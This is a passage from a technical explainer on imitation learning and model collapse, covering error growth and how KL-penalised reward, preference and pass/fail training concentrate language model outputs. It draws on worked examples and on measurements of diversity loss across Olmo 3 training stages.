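plus a constant that doesn't depend on T. Here ε is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve across the situations visited during training. The term u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 2 and ε is one in 1,000, a task of 1,000 steps has an extra cost of about 2 plus the constant, compared with a bound of 1,000 for ordinary imitation.

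The advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable. A car that drifts on a wide road can return to its lane, so u is small. If one wrong action sends it over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. In tests by Ross and colleagues, DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game with a human demonstrator and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the demonstrator.

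When demonstrators differ, it also matters whom the developer asks for corrections. If a robot has drifted slightly left of the pillar, one person may tell it to go right and another may tell it to go left. Both corrections are safe, but a regression policy trained on them would again output their average. Asking only one person may avoid this, but the policy would then learn only that person's preferences.

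### Does the error have to grow with the square?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap in performance between ordinary imitation and querying the demonstrator depends partly on the loss function. For years, researchers had taken the quadratic bound to mean that ordinary imitation was much worse. The older analysis counts how often the policy picks the wrong action. Foster, Block and Misra instead analysed the logarithmic loss used for language models, and considered a whole sequence of actions at once.

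If the demonstrator is deterministic, a policy can lose reward only in sequences where it departs from her actions at some point. The loss is at most R, the largest total reward available, multiplied by the chance of any departure. Minimising logarithmic loss controls that chance, and with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in reward is at most

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could choose from. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this comes to 1.4 per cent of R, however long the task is. If every step is worth one point, that is 1.4 points in a task of 100 steps and 14 in a task of 1,000. The shortfall grows in proportion to the length and not to its square.

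The result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, whose bound takes the error per step as given. It requires that one of the candidate policies match the demonstrator exactly and that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as language models and most robot policies do. A learner with a separate policy for every step has much more to learn, and its shortfall can still grow quadratically.

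Under these conditions, querying the demonstrator can't improve on the linear rate in general. But Foster and colleagues describe special cases where it helps a great deal, such as when the demonstrator's opening moves are complicated but a bad opening is easy to correct.

In their experiments on a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall, as a share of the demonstrator's reward, didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task where the model had to close brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences need a more complicated policy. These tests favoured imitation because the demonstrators were neural networks with the same architecture as the imitators, which guaranteed that the imitators could represent the demonstrators' policies. Nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is a person.

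### What changes when demonstrators vary

The older analysis does not work when a situation has more than one correct action. In the corridor example, two people chosen at random pass the pillar on different sides 42 per cent of the time, so even a perfect copy of the population would differ from a new demonstration that often. Counting these differences as mistakes would make ε large for a system that had made none.

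Foster and colleagues instead measure the distance between two distributions over whole sequences. They use the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are equal. For any demonstrator in the candidate set, including one who acts at random, training with logarithmic loss keeps this distance below

2 · log(|Π| / δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the task. A learner that meets the conditions can therefore learn how often people take each complete route, as well as how to finish the task.

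Reward is a different matter. When the demonstrator's choices vary, the shortfall depends on how much those choices affect the result:

σ² = Σ E[(V(x_h) − Q(x_h, a_h))²]

V is the average future reward from situation x_h, Q is the average future reward after taking action a_h there, and the sum runs over the steps of the task. If both sides of the pillar are equally good, V and Q are equal, σ² is zero, and the shortfall has nearly the same bound as with a deterministic demonstrator. The difficulty here comes from demonstrators whose choices vary in quality, not from variety among equally good actions.

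When every step carries a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length, even if the learner can query the demonstrator. If no single choice can change the final result by more than a fixed amount, the number grows only in proportion to the length.

Lasting differences between people create another problem, because a single candidate policy has to match the whole group. In the town described earlier, each resident has a fixed habit, and half of them always send A. A policy that receives only the latest message can match the town's proportions at every reply and still not behave like any resident. It would send A ten times in a row in about one in 1,000 ten-reply conversations, whereas half the residents always do. To reproduce the residents' behaviour, it needs to receive either the earlier replies or the identity of the person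 it is imitating. Language models usually receive the conversation so far, but many robot policies receive only the current observation.

### Small errors in continuous actions

The guarantee for deterministic demonstrators assumes that a policy can match their actions exactly. This is possible for a language model choosing tokens, but a robot almost never picks exactly the same steering angle as a person. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give the example of a learner that sees n exact values of a smooth function. It can predict the rest to within about 1/n, yet its chance of getting a new value exactly right can be zero.

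The errors have to be measured by size instead, and small errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away quickly. They then considered any learner that produces a smooth policy, with either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. In at least one of the tasks, the error in use is at least a constant times

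min(1.05^H · ε_n, 1 / (M L²))

H is the number of steps, ε_n is the scale of the error achievable in situations the demonstrator encounters, and L and M limit how sharply the policy can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 132 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200, although the second term eventually stops the growth.

The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own demonstrator, and the two demonstrators' recordings are indistinguishable to the learner. Each demonstrator keeps her own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would keep both worlds stable, but it wouldn't imitate either demonstrator. As in the earlier problem, several rules fit the same data, but here the wrong rule also makes its own errors grow. Given information about how the world responds to its actions, the learner could reject the unstable rules.

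In a simulation of one such system, a policy trained by squared error drifted increasingly far from the correct path. A diffusion policy drifted less, and one that carried out four or eight actions before taking a new observation drifted less still. But all of them eventually did worse than sending random commands or no commands at all, which produced errors that didn't build up. The system was designed to be hard, and the theorem shows only that such systems exist, so it is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result for the walking figure, which also used continuous actions.

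These results help explain why Pan and colleagues found that flow policies could have an advantage that didn't come from people's varied routes. More flexible policies can avoid this particular problem when the demonstrator only ever does one thing. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth without further interaction if the system may be unstable.

Variety in the recordings can help more directly. If the demonstrator's sequences are spread widely enough around the usual path, and her actions correct disturbances, ordinary imitation avoids the exponential growth. People who wobble and recover show the robot what to do when it wobbles. But if two groups of people steer perfectly past opposite sides of a pillar, they provide two routes without showing how to return to either. The theorem also concerns a single deterministic demonstrator, so it doesn't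 establish that pooling different people's recordings would be enough.

### When models learn from other models' output

A model's output can also enter the training data of later models, because people publish generated text and developers deliberately train on it. Rare behaviour can then be lost in any round of training. Suppose each new model learns from 1,000 outputs of the previous one and reproduces each behaviour exactly as often as it appears in them. A behaviour that starts at a frequency of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first round. The chance of losing it rises to 53 per cent after two rounds and about 84 per cent after ten, because a behaviour that reaches zero can't come back.

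Common behaviours eventually disappear too. With the four replies to the late colleague and 100 outputs per round, the expected collision probability rises from 0.365 to 0.43 after ten rounds and 0.77 after 100. In the end only one reply is left, even though training doesn't favour any of them. It will be A half the time and D one time in twenty.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the equivalent result for a bell curve. If each model learns only from the previous one's samples, the variance shrinks to zero, while the average wanders away from the original data. Keeping the original data and adding every later generation to it prevents this. With n samples per generation, the expected variance settles at a fixed fraction of its original value:

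sin(π / √n) / (π / √n)

That is 84 per cent for 10 samples and 98 per cent for 100. The original data needn't remain a large part of the total, and after 99 further generations they make up only 1 per cent of it. Keeping all the data matters in this model because it gives each new generation less influence than the last.

Filtering generated data can undo this benefit. Developers often generate more examples than they need and keep those that most resemble trusted real data. Qiao and colleagues proved that if the filter always favours examples near one target, the variance falls to zero even when all earlier data stay in the pool. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then slowly. The proof assumes bell-shaped data and a filter with a single target, but the situation is realistic. For example, a hospital that checks generated records against those of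 its own patients will reject valid records of the kinds of patients it never sees.

To test this on images, the researchers trained generators for ten rounds, keeping a quarter of the generated images each time. They divided the real images unevenly among ten parties, so a filter using one party's images relied on an unrepresentative sample. The table gives recall, roughly the proportion of real images that have a close counterpart among the generated ones. A generator with higher recall covers more of the variety in the real images.

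| How candidates were chosen | CIFAR-10 (objects) | STL-10 (objects) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Nearest the centres of clusters | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Nearest the average real image | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Matching the spread of real images | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Scored against all ten parties' data | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, each filter with a skewed reference covered less than random choice did, but on the faces, the same filters covered much more. Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so alike in structure that even an unrepresentative sample is a useful guide. Selection bias therefore doesn't always reduce variety. Using all ten parties' data worked best throughout, and the method didn't require them to share their images. After the first model, the training pool contained only generated images, so the experiment doesn't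 show how much keeping real ones would have helped.

Using several different models may also slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed amount of encyclopedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model. In each round, they pooled and shuffled the text the models generated, then divided it among the models for further training. They measured perplexity on the original human text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means a model predicts the text better.

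A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but averaged over ten rounds, four models did best in both model families tested. The group of 16 began badly but improved over the rounds. With larger models, the single model deteriorated more sharply, and a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Hodel and West argue that text from a different model gives a model something new to learn, whereas its own output mostly repeats what it already represents.

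Replacing a tenth of the generated text with original human text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but the advantage of using several models still grew over time. Each model in a larger group also trained on less data, which may have protected it from bad data, though follow-up tests suggested that this couldn't explain the whole effect. Perplexity doesn't show whether the models' own writing became more varied, because a model can predict human text badly if it repeats itself or if it produces too much text that people would never write.

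## How preference and reward training concentrate behaviour

Base training and supervised fine-tuning use a loss that is lowest when the model sends each reply as often as people do. Preference and reward training instead optimise for a reward, which measures how good a reply is, not how many people send it. If "No problem" (A) scores slightly higher than the other three replies to the late colleague, a model trained for reward alone should always send A.

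Developers usually start with a model that already writes well and train it to maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, training could lead to strange text that happens to score highly. The strength of the penalty, which researchers call β, largely determines how much variety remains.

### The best possible model under the standard objective

Let q₀(a) be the starting model's probability for reply a, and r(a) the reward for that reply. Training looks for the model q that maximises

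J(q) = Σ q(a) · r(a) − β · KL(q‖q₀)

The first term is the expected reward, and the KL divergence measures how far the model has moved. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

g(a) = q₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β · log(g(a)/q₀(a)) + β · log Z. When we put this into the objective, q₀ cancels out:

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q‖g)

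The first term doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when q equals g, so g is the optimum. Training for reward with this penalty is therefore a kind of imitation whose target is a reweighted copy of the starting model.

Suppose the starting model has learned the human shares perfectly, the other replies all have the same reward, and A's reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.1, A's probability is multiplied by exp(2), or about 7.4, before rescaling. Its share rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

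| Penalty strength | A / B / C / D, per cent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 / 30 / 15 / 5 | 2.7 |
| β = 1 | 55 / 27 / 13.5 / 4.5 | 2.5 |
| β = 0.1 | 88 / 7 / 4 / 1 | 1.3 |
| β = 0.05 | 98.2 / 1.1 / 0.5 / 0.2 | 1.04 |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A difference in reward between two responses has an exponential effect on their relative probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers commonly set β to 0.001. At that setting, if two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, the optimum makes the higher-reward response more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

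Rewards can also increase variety. If "Take your time" (D) had the 0.2 advantage instead of A, its share at β = 0.1 would rise from 5 to 28 per cent, and the effective number would increase from 2.7 to 3.5. To match A's share, D would need an advantage of β · log(0.50/0.05), or 0.23. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the choice of β as a choice between common responses with lower rewards and rare responses with higher ones. In one of their simulations, the better of two good actions started out about one-seventh as likely as the other and became more likely only when β fell below 0.132.

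### Why changing the direction of the penalty doesn't solve the problem

Some researchers have blamed lost variety on the direction of the KL divergence, which isn't symmetric. In the corridor example, where people steer a robot past either side of a pillar, a developer might fit a single bell curve to the two routes. Minimising forward KL, KL(people‖model), stretches the curve over both routes, so textbooks call it "mass covering". Minimising reverse KL, KL(model‖people), puts the curve on one route, so they call it "mode seeking". Since the usual penalty is a reverse KL, switching to forward KL looks like a way to keep more variety.

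GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for two reasons. The textbook contrast depends on the model being too simple to match the target. A flexible model can represent both routes, and either divergence then reaches zero at the same distribution. The penalty in reward training also measures the distance to the starting model, not to the target, so reversing it changes the target itself. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

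q(a) = β · q₀(a) / (Λ − r(a))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the four-reply example at β = 0.1, the forward penalty lowers A's share from 88 per cent to 81. Keeping the usual reverse penalty and raising β to 1 would lower it to 55 per cent, so the strength of the penalty matters more here than its direction. Direction makes a large difference to rare replies when the penalty is very weak. At β = 0.01, the model still gives reply D about once in 400 replies with the forward penalty, compared with about once in five billion with the reverse penalty. But even with the forward penalty, A makes up nearly 98 per cent of replies.

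### Equal rewards leave rare answers rare

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel:

g(a) / g(b) = q₀(a) / q₀(b)

This holds for every β, and forward KL gives the same result. If the starting model sends A ten times as often as D, the optimum does too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of variety because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability. That goal makes sense when searching for new drugs or proofs, where a rare solution may be as useful as a common one, but it isn't the right test for imitation. If all four replies earn the same reward and the starting model sends each as often as people do, so does the optimum, and there is no mode collapse.

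Their experiment with equal rewards nevertheless produced collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random, in a required format, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. They repeated this with several values of β and several random seeds. With ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model already preferred.

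The optimum can't explain this, because it would have kept the starting ratio between the two numbers. The remaining collapsed runs apparently favoured 2 over 1, which the optimum would never have done either. Something in the training process must have pushed the model past the optimum or stopped it from getting there.

### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Rewards are also rarely equal when they come from people's judgements. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators have a typicality bias, meaning they tend to prefer familiar text when responses are equally correct. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Annotators could therefore prefer a standard joke to a slightly unusual one that is at least as funny.

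Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

r(a) = r_true(a) + α · log q₀(a)

plus noise. Here r_true is the response's real quality and q₀(a) is its probability under a base model, which serves as a measure of how typical the text is. If α is above zero, typical text gets a bonus.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. They measured typicality with two large base models, which gave estimates for α of 0.57 ± 0.07 and 0.65 ± 0.07, both clearly above zero.

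Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

g(a) ∝ q₀(a)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(a)/β)

Among equally good replies, the second factor is the same for all of them. What remains is the starting model's distribution raised to a power above 1, which is the effect of lowering the temperature to

T = β / (α + β)

If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5, and the four replies lose as much variety as they did earlier at that setting. But this concentration is part of what the model has learned, so sampling at temperature 1 doesn't remove it.

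The strength of the effect in real training is uncertain. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the formula gives a temperature of 0.15, at which the model would send A about 97 per cent of the time. But the estimate of α comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a bias of 0.57 on the average is a bias of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1 the temperature would then be 0.95, which would hardly affect variety. At β = 0.001 it would be 0.15 again. The estimate shows that the bias exists in these ratings, but its effect on a trained model also depends on the length of the responses, the scale of the rewards and β.

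Part of the apparent bias may also reflect reasonable judgement. One of two equally correct responses can be clearer or better organised, and a base model may assign it a higher probability. Matching the pairs on correctness doesn't rule out this explanation. But the effect on variety is similar whether annotators reward clarity or familiarity, because the replies that were already common gain the most in both cases.

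### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose annotators compare only A and B, and 60 per cent of them prefer A. As we saw earlier, a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these judgements gives A a score about 0.41 higher. Under the optimum, the odds of A against B become

starting odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the starting model sent the two replies equally often, the trained model would send A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1, matching the annotators, and 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. A modest majority among annotators can thus lead the model to give the same reply almost every time, even when the developer keeps every individual judgement and the reward model predicts them perfectly. Direct preference optimisation, the method used for Olmo 3, has the same optimum in this case because its loss incorporates the formula.

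With more than two responses, a single reward may be unable to fit the judgements. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equally large groups judge three responses, X, Y and Z. The first group's rewards are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. Each group follows the Bradley–Terry formula with its own rewards, and the judgements are anonymous.

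Across both groups, people prefer X to Z 57.5 per cent of the time and Y to Z 52.0 per cent of the time. Any single set of scores that matches these two figures implies that people prefer X to Y 55.5 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 49.8 per cent. More data wouldn't remove this error, because it comes from describing two groups with one reward.

Training still produces a ranking, which Siththaranjan and colleagues identify as the Borda count, in a result that Shirali and colleagues adapt to direct preference optimisation. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. With unlimited data, training most raises the probability of the responses with the highest Borda counts, relative to the starting model. The Borda count depends on which alternatives the developer happened to include. In the example, Y ranks above X if Z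 makes up 2 per cent of the responses sampled for comparison, but X ranks above Y if Z makes up 4 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people hold their preferences. In a second example, three groups of equal size judge summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count, so training favours them, even though long and short summaries have a higher average reward.

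In this second example, medium summaries beat each of the others in only 50.3 per cent of comparisons, because the strong preferences of the first two groups largely cancel out. If the starting model produces all three lengths equally often, then training at β = 0.1 gives medium summaries 36 per cent and the other two 32 per cent each, whereas a model trained on the groups' average reward would almost never write a medium summary. Disagreement can therefore preserve variety if β isn't too small, but at β = 0.001 the same tiny majority would make nearly every summary medium.

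Shirali and colleagues regard the average reward across groups as the natural goal for a single model that serves everyone, but they prove that nobody can learn it from anonymous judgements. Once a preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often people choose the option they prefer. If 60 per cent of people prefer X to Y by 5 points and 40 per cent prefer Y by 5, people choose X 59.9 per cent of the time, and X has the higher average reward. If the 40 per cent prefer Y by 10 points instead, X's share of choices falls only to 59.6 per cent, but Y now has the higher average reward. To do better, a developer needs some information about who made which judgement.

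To check that such conflicts arise outside invented examples, the researchers used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average reward was highest for the last answer, "not at all likely". The researchers calculated these results from survey answers without training a language model, but they show that real groups can be divided enough for the choice of rule to matter.

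### Pass/fail rewards in theory

For mathematics and programming, developers often train without preferences. Software checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Every correct answer gets the same reward, so one might expect this method to preserve the variety among them.

In theory, it does. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls the ideal result the filtered model, which is the starting model with the wrong answers removed and the other probabilities rescaled. If a checker rejects only D, the filtered model has the same shares as the data in the earlier example after the company deleted D. The optimum approaches these shares as β approaches zero. Changing β changes how often the optimal model still sends D but leaves the ratios among the accepted replies the same.

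This result depends on the penalty. Without it, any model that never sends D has the highest possible expected reward, whether it keeps the ratios or always sends A. With even a small penalty, the filtered model scores higher than every other model that never sends D, because it is closest to the starting model.

The β needed to reach a given accuracy depends on how accurate the starting model is. Dymetman calculates that getting 90 per cent of answers right requires a β of about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10 per cent of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Using the same β for all prompts therefore puts different amounts of pressure on easy and hard ones.

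### Why training narrows correct answers anyway

A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case training can only approximate it. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model keeps the starting model's ratios among the correct answers and is right 93 per cent of the time. Another gives a single answer 88 per cent of the time but is right 98 per cent of the time. When β is below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the objective, because its small gain in accuracy outweighs its much larger distance from the starting model.

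Dymetman argues that this favours concentrated models in general. A language model can easily memorise one correct answer token by token. Keeping every correct answer in its original proportion is much harder, because each token's probability must depend on all the correct continuations. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a proof.

He tested it on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The trained model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, without access to the first. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on three sequences: 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the six correct sequences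 that don't repeat a single token throughout.

The model's limits don't explain why it collapsed all the way to a single sequence. A model that always began and ended with 0, but varied the middle token, would be right every time without using the first token. It would also be closer to the starting model than one that always produced 000, so it would score higher on the objective. Training must therefore have got stuck at a worse solution. Dymetman found similar behaviour in a version that could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, it still collapsed, but much less if he first trained it with a larger β and then continued from there with the small one.

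Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) offer an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They look at how each step of training changes the model's score for each reply. For expected reward without a penalty, the slope for one reply is

∂J/∂s(a) = q(a) · (r(a) − average reward)

Cross-entropy training pushes up the probability of replies that the model gives too rarely. In reward training, the push is proportional to the probability the model already gives the reply. When two equally good replies earn the same reward, the more common one gets the larger push, which makes it more common still and its next push larger.

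We can illustrate this with the four-reply example by giving D a reward of 0 and each of the other replies a reward of 1. For the table, we assume exact updates in very small steps, no penalty, and a separate score for each reply.

| D's share | A / B / C, per cent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (start) | 50 / 30 / 15 | 2.7 |
| 0.9% | 62 / 26 / 11 | 2.2 |
| 0.2% | 73 / 20 / 7 | 1.7 |
| 0.03% | 85 / 11 / 4 | 1.3 |
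| 0% (filtered model) | 53 / 32 / 16 | 2.5 |

Training was meant to remove only D, but it also pushes the probabilities of B and C towards zero, although they have the same reward as A. This process slows because a correct reply's advantage over the average reward equals the model's failure rate, which is close to zero once the model hardly ever sends D. A developer who stops training at that point may keep a good deal of variety.

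Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable with or without a KL penalty, because their equation describes expected reward alone. A penalty adds a second term to the slope, which pulls the model back towards the starting ratios, and the two terms balance at the optimum derived above. But the pull on each reply is also proportional to that reply's own probability, so it is weak once B and C have become very rare. This would explain how a small β can leave a model stuck far from its optimum, as in Dymetman's experiment, and perhaps why so many runs of the "1 or 2" experiment collapsed.

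In one of their tests, an agent moved across a grid to either of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to the first and seven to the second. The researchers trained it with GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average of a group of attempts, and added a bonus for randomness. The agent found both end points early on, so insufficient exploration can't explain why it went to the first nearly every time by the end of training. Training may similarly favour ideas that a language model can express in many ways over ideas with few natural wordings.

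Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on HypoSpace, this time with a KL penalty. HypoSpace is a set of problems with many correct solutions, such as finding every causal diagram that fits some observations. After ordinary GRPO training, samples from the models covered 16 per cent of the correct solutions in causal problems, 32 per cent in problems about three-dimensional shapes and 9.5 per cent in problems about logical rules. Dividing each reward by how often its solution appeared in the group raised coverage to 44, 90 and 61 per cent. They don't report the models' coverage before training, so it's unclear how much variety ordinary training removed.

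### Whether a penalty prevents collapse

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in an appendix to *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they argue that a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness prevent mode collapse. They train one model to write subtly wrong steps in mathematical arguments and another to detect them, and apply both terms to each model. Their proof uses the same optimum, in which the starting model's probability for each response is multiplied by an exponential. An exponential is always above zero, so any response that the starting model could produce keeps some probability after training.

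The proof is correct, but it shows very little about variety. In the four-reply example at β = 0.01, D still has a probability of about one in five billion. The model could answer every late colleague for years without sending D, and its effective number would be 1 to eight decimal places. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so the same argument would show that no language model can ever collapse. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the best actions as the penalty weakens.

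The formula does support a more useful guarantee. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the optimum satisfies

g(a) ≥ q₀(a) · exp(−R/β)

With R = 0.2 and β = 1, D's share can't fall below 4.1 per cent, whichever replies the rewards favour. With β = 0.1, the limit is 0.7 per cent. A strong enough penalty therefore protects rare replies, but it also lets the model keep more of the behaviour that the rewards were meant to discourage. These limits apply to the optimum, which training may not reach. Dymetman's experiment used the penalty throughout, yet the model almost stopped producing eight of the nine correct sequences.

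## How much variety language models lose in training

The theory of reward training predicts that a model's output will become more concentrated, but not how much variety a released model has lost or at which stage. To measure this, researchers need versions of a model from every stage, which the makers of Olmo 3 have released. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of these versions, each with 7 billion parameters.

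### Three lines of training from one base model

All 13 models belong to one family built from a single base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through direct preference optimisation on about 200,000 pairs of responses, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check.

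The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its models answer without written reasoning. Its fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. Its 2.2 million examples came from more sources, including several versions of GPT. The six RL-Zero models skipped fine-tuning and preference training, so their reinforcement learning started from the base model.

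The 15 tasks included summarising, programming, mathematics, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested values. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt at temperature 0.6. The researchers removed any written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

Their main measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes for each text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. The semantic diversity of K responses is one minus the average similarity between them:

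D = 1 − 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summing over every pair of responses

The base model had an average D of 0.32 across the 15 tasks. The table shows how much of its diversity remained after each stage.

| Line | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

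### Why the data matter as well as the method

Think and Instruct both ended up with a little over a third of the base model's diversity, but they lost it at different stages. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and its own fine-tuning raised this to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore reduced variety with one dataset and increased it with another. This fits the derivation for cross-entropy, which moves a model towards the variety in its data whether the model starts with more or less.

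Karouzos and colleagues suggest that two teacher models wrote responses that were too similar, and they advise developers to use more teachers. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct data also left out the written reasoning and added other kinds of task, such as calling external software.

Preference training reduced variety by 23 percentage points in the Instruct line and four in the Think line. Instruct also lost more as a share of the variety each line had before this stage, at 37 per cent compared with 11 per cent for Think. The researchers explain the gap by suggesting that a model whose outputs already vary little gives similar responses to the same prompt, so the preferred and rejected responses differ too little for training to change the model much. They didn't test this, and the two lines also used different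 preference data.

Reinforcement learning did not penalise models for moving away from the starting model, so in theory they could collapse onto one correct answer. Something like this happened to Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where D fell from 0.141 to 0.078. On most tasks the changes were small, and Think's diversity rose slightly. The effect may have been so uneven because the checkable rewards apply to only some of the tasks.

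The RL-Zero figure is weaker evidence in favour of reward training than it looks, because most of these models had changed little. They solved between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. One model trained for longer on code is an exception. Its success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from under 2 per cent to 66.5 per cent, while D went from 0.41 to 0.44.

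### Different words for similar content

The researchers used three other measures. One counts distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length. Another uses a program to judge whether one response follows from another. Its score is 0 if all the responses imply each other, 1 if they are logically unrelated, and more than 1 if they tend to contradict each other. The third, the Vendi score, turns the embedding similarities into an effective number of different responses, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they have nothing in common. The table shows the results for story writing.

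| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words and phrases | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Semantic diversity, D | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logical diversity | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Training more than tripled the variety of the stories as measured by word counts, but reduced it by over 60 per cent as measured by embeddings. The two measures can disagree because a trained model can tell much the same story in many different ways. The base model's word count may also be low because base models sometimes repeat themselves within a long text.

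The stories did improve. A language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97 per cent of the time. But if such a judge favours typical text, as many annotators do, it will undervalue the base model's unusual stories.

On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity. Its answers still tended to contradict one another (logical diversity was 1.04), but Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was just inconsistent. Their measures also don't identify which opinions disappeared.

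### Removing the written reasoning

The Think models might give uniform answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the models answer directly. They conclude that this recovered no diversity on any task, so the loss must lie in what the models learned, not in the format of their answers.

Their own results don't fully support that. The table gives D for the final Think model.

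| Task | Base | Think with reasoning | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

The conclusion holds on average for the 12 tasks other than summarising. But the summaries became much more varied, and those of Reddit posts nearly returned to the base level. They also became worse. The judge preferred 38 per cent of Think's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries when the model reasoned, but only 12.5 per cent when it did not. Some of the recovered variety may therefore come from poor summaries. Accuracy on mathematics and programming also fell, by 18 to 32 percentage points on most tasks.

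### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

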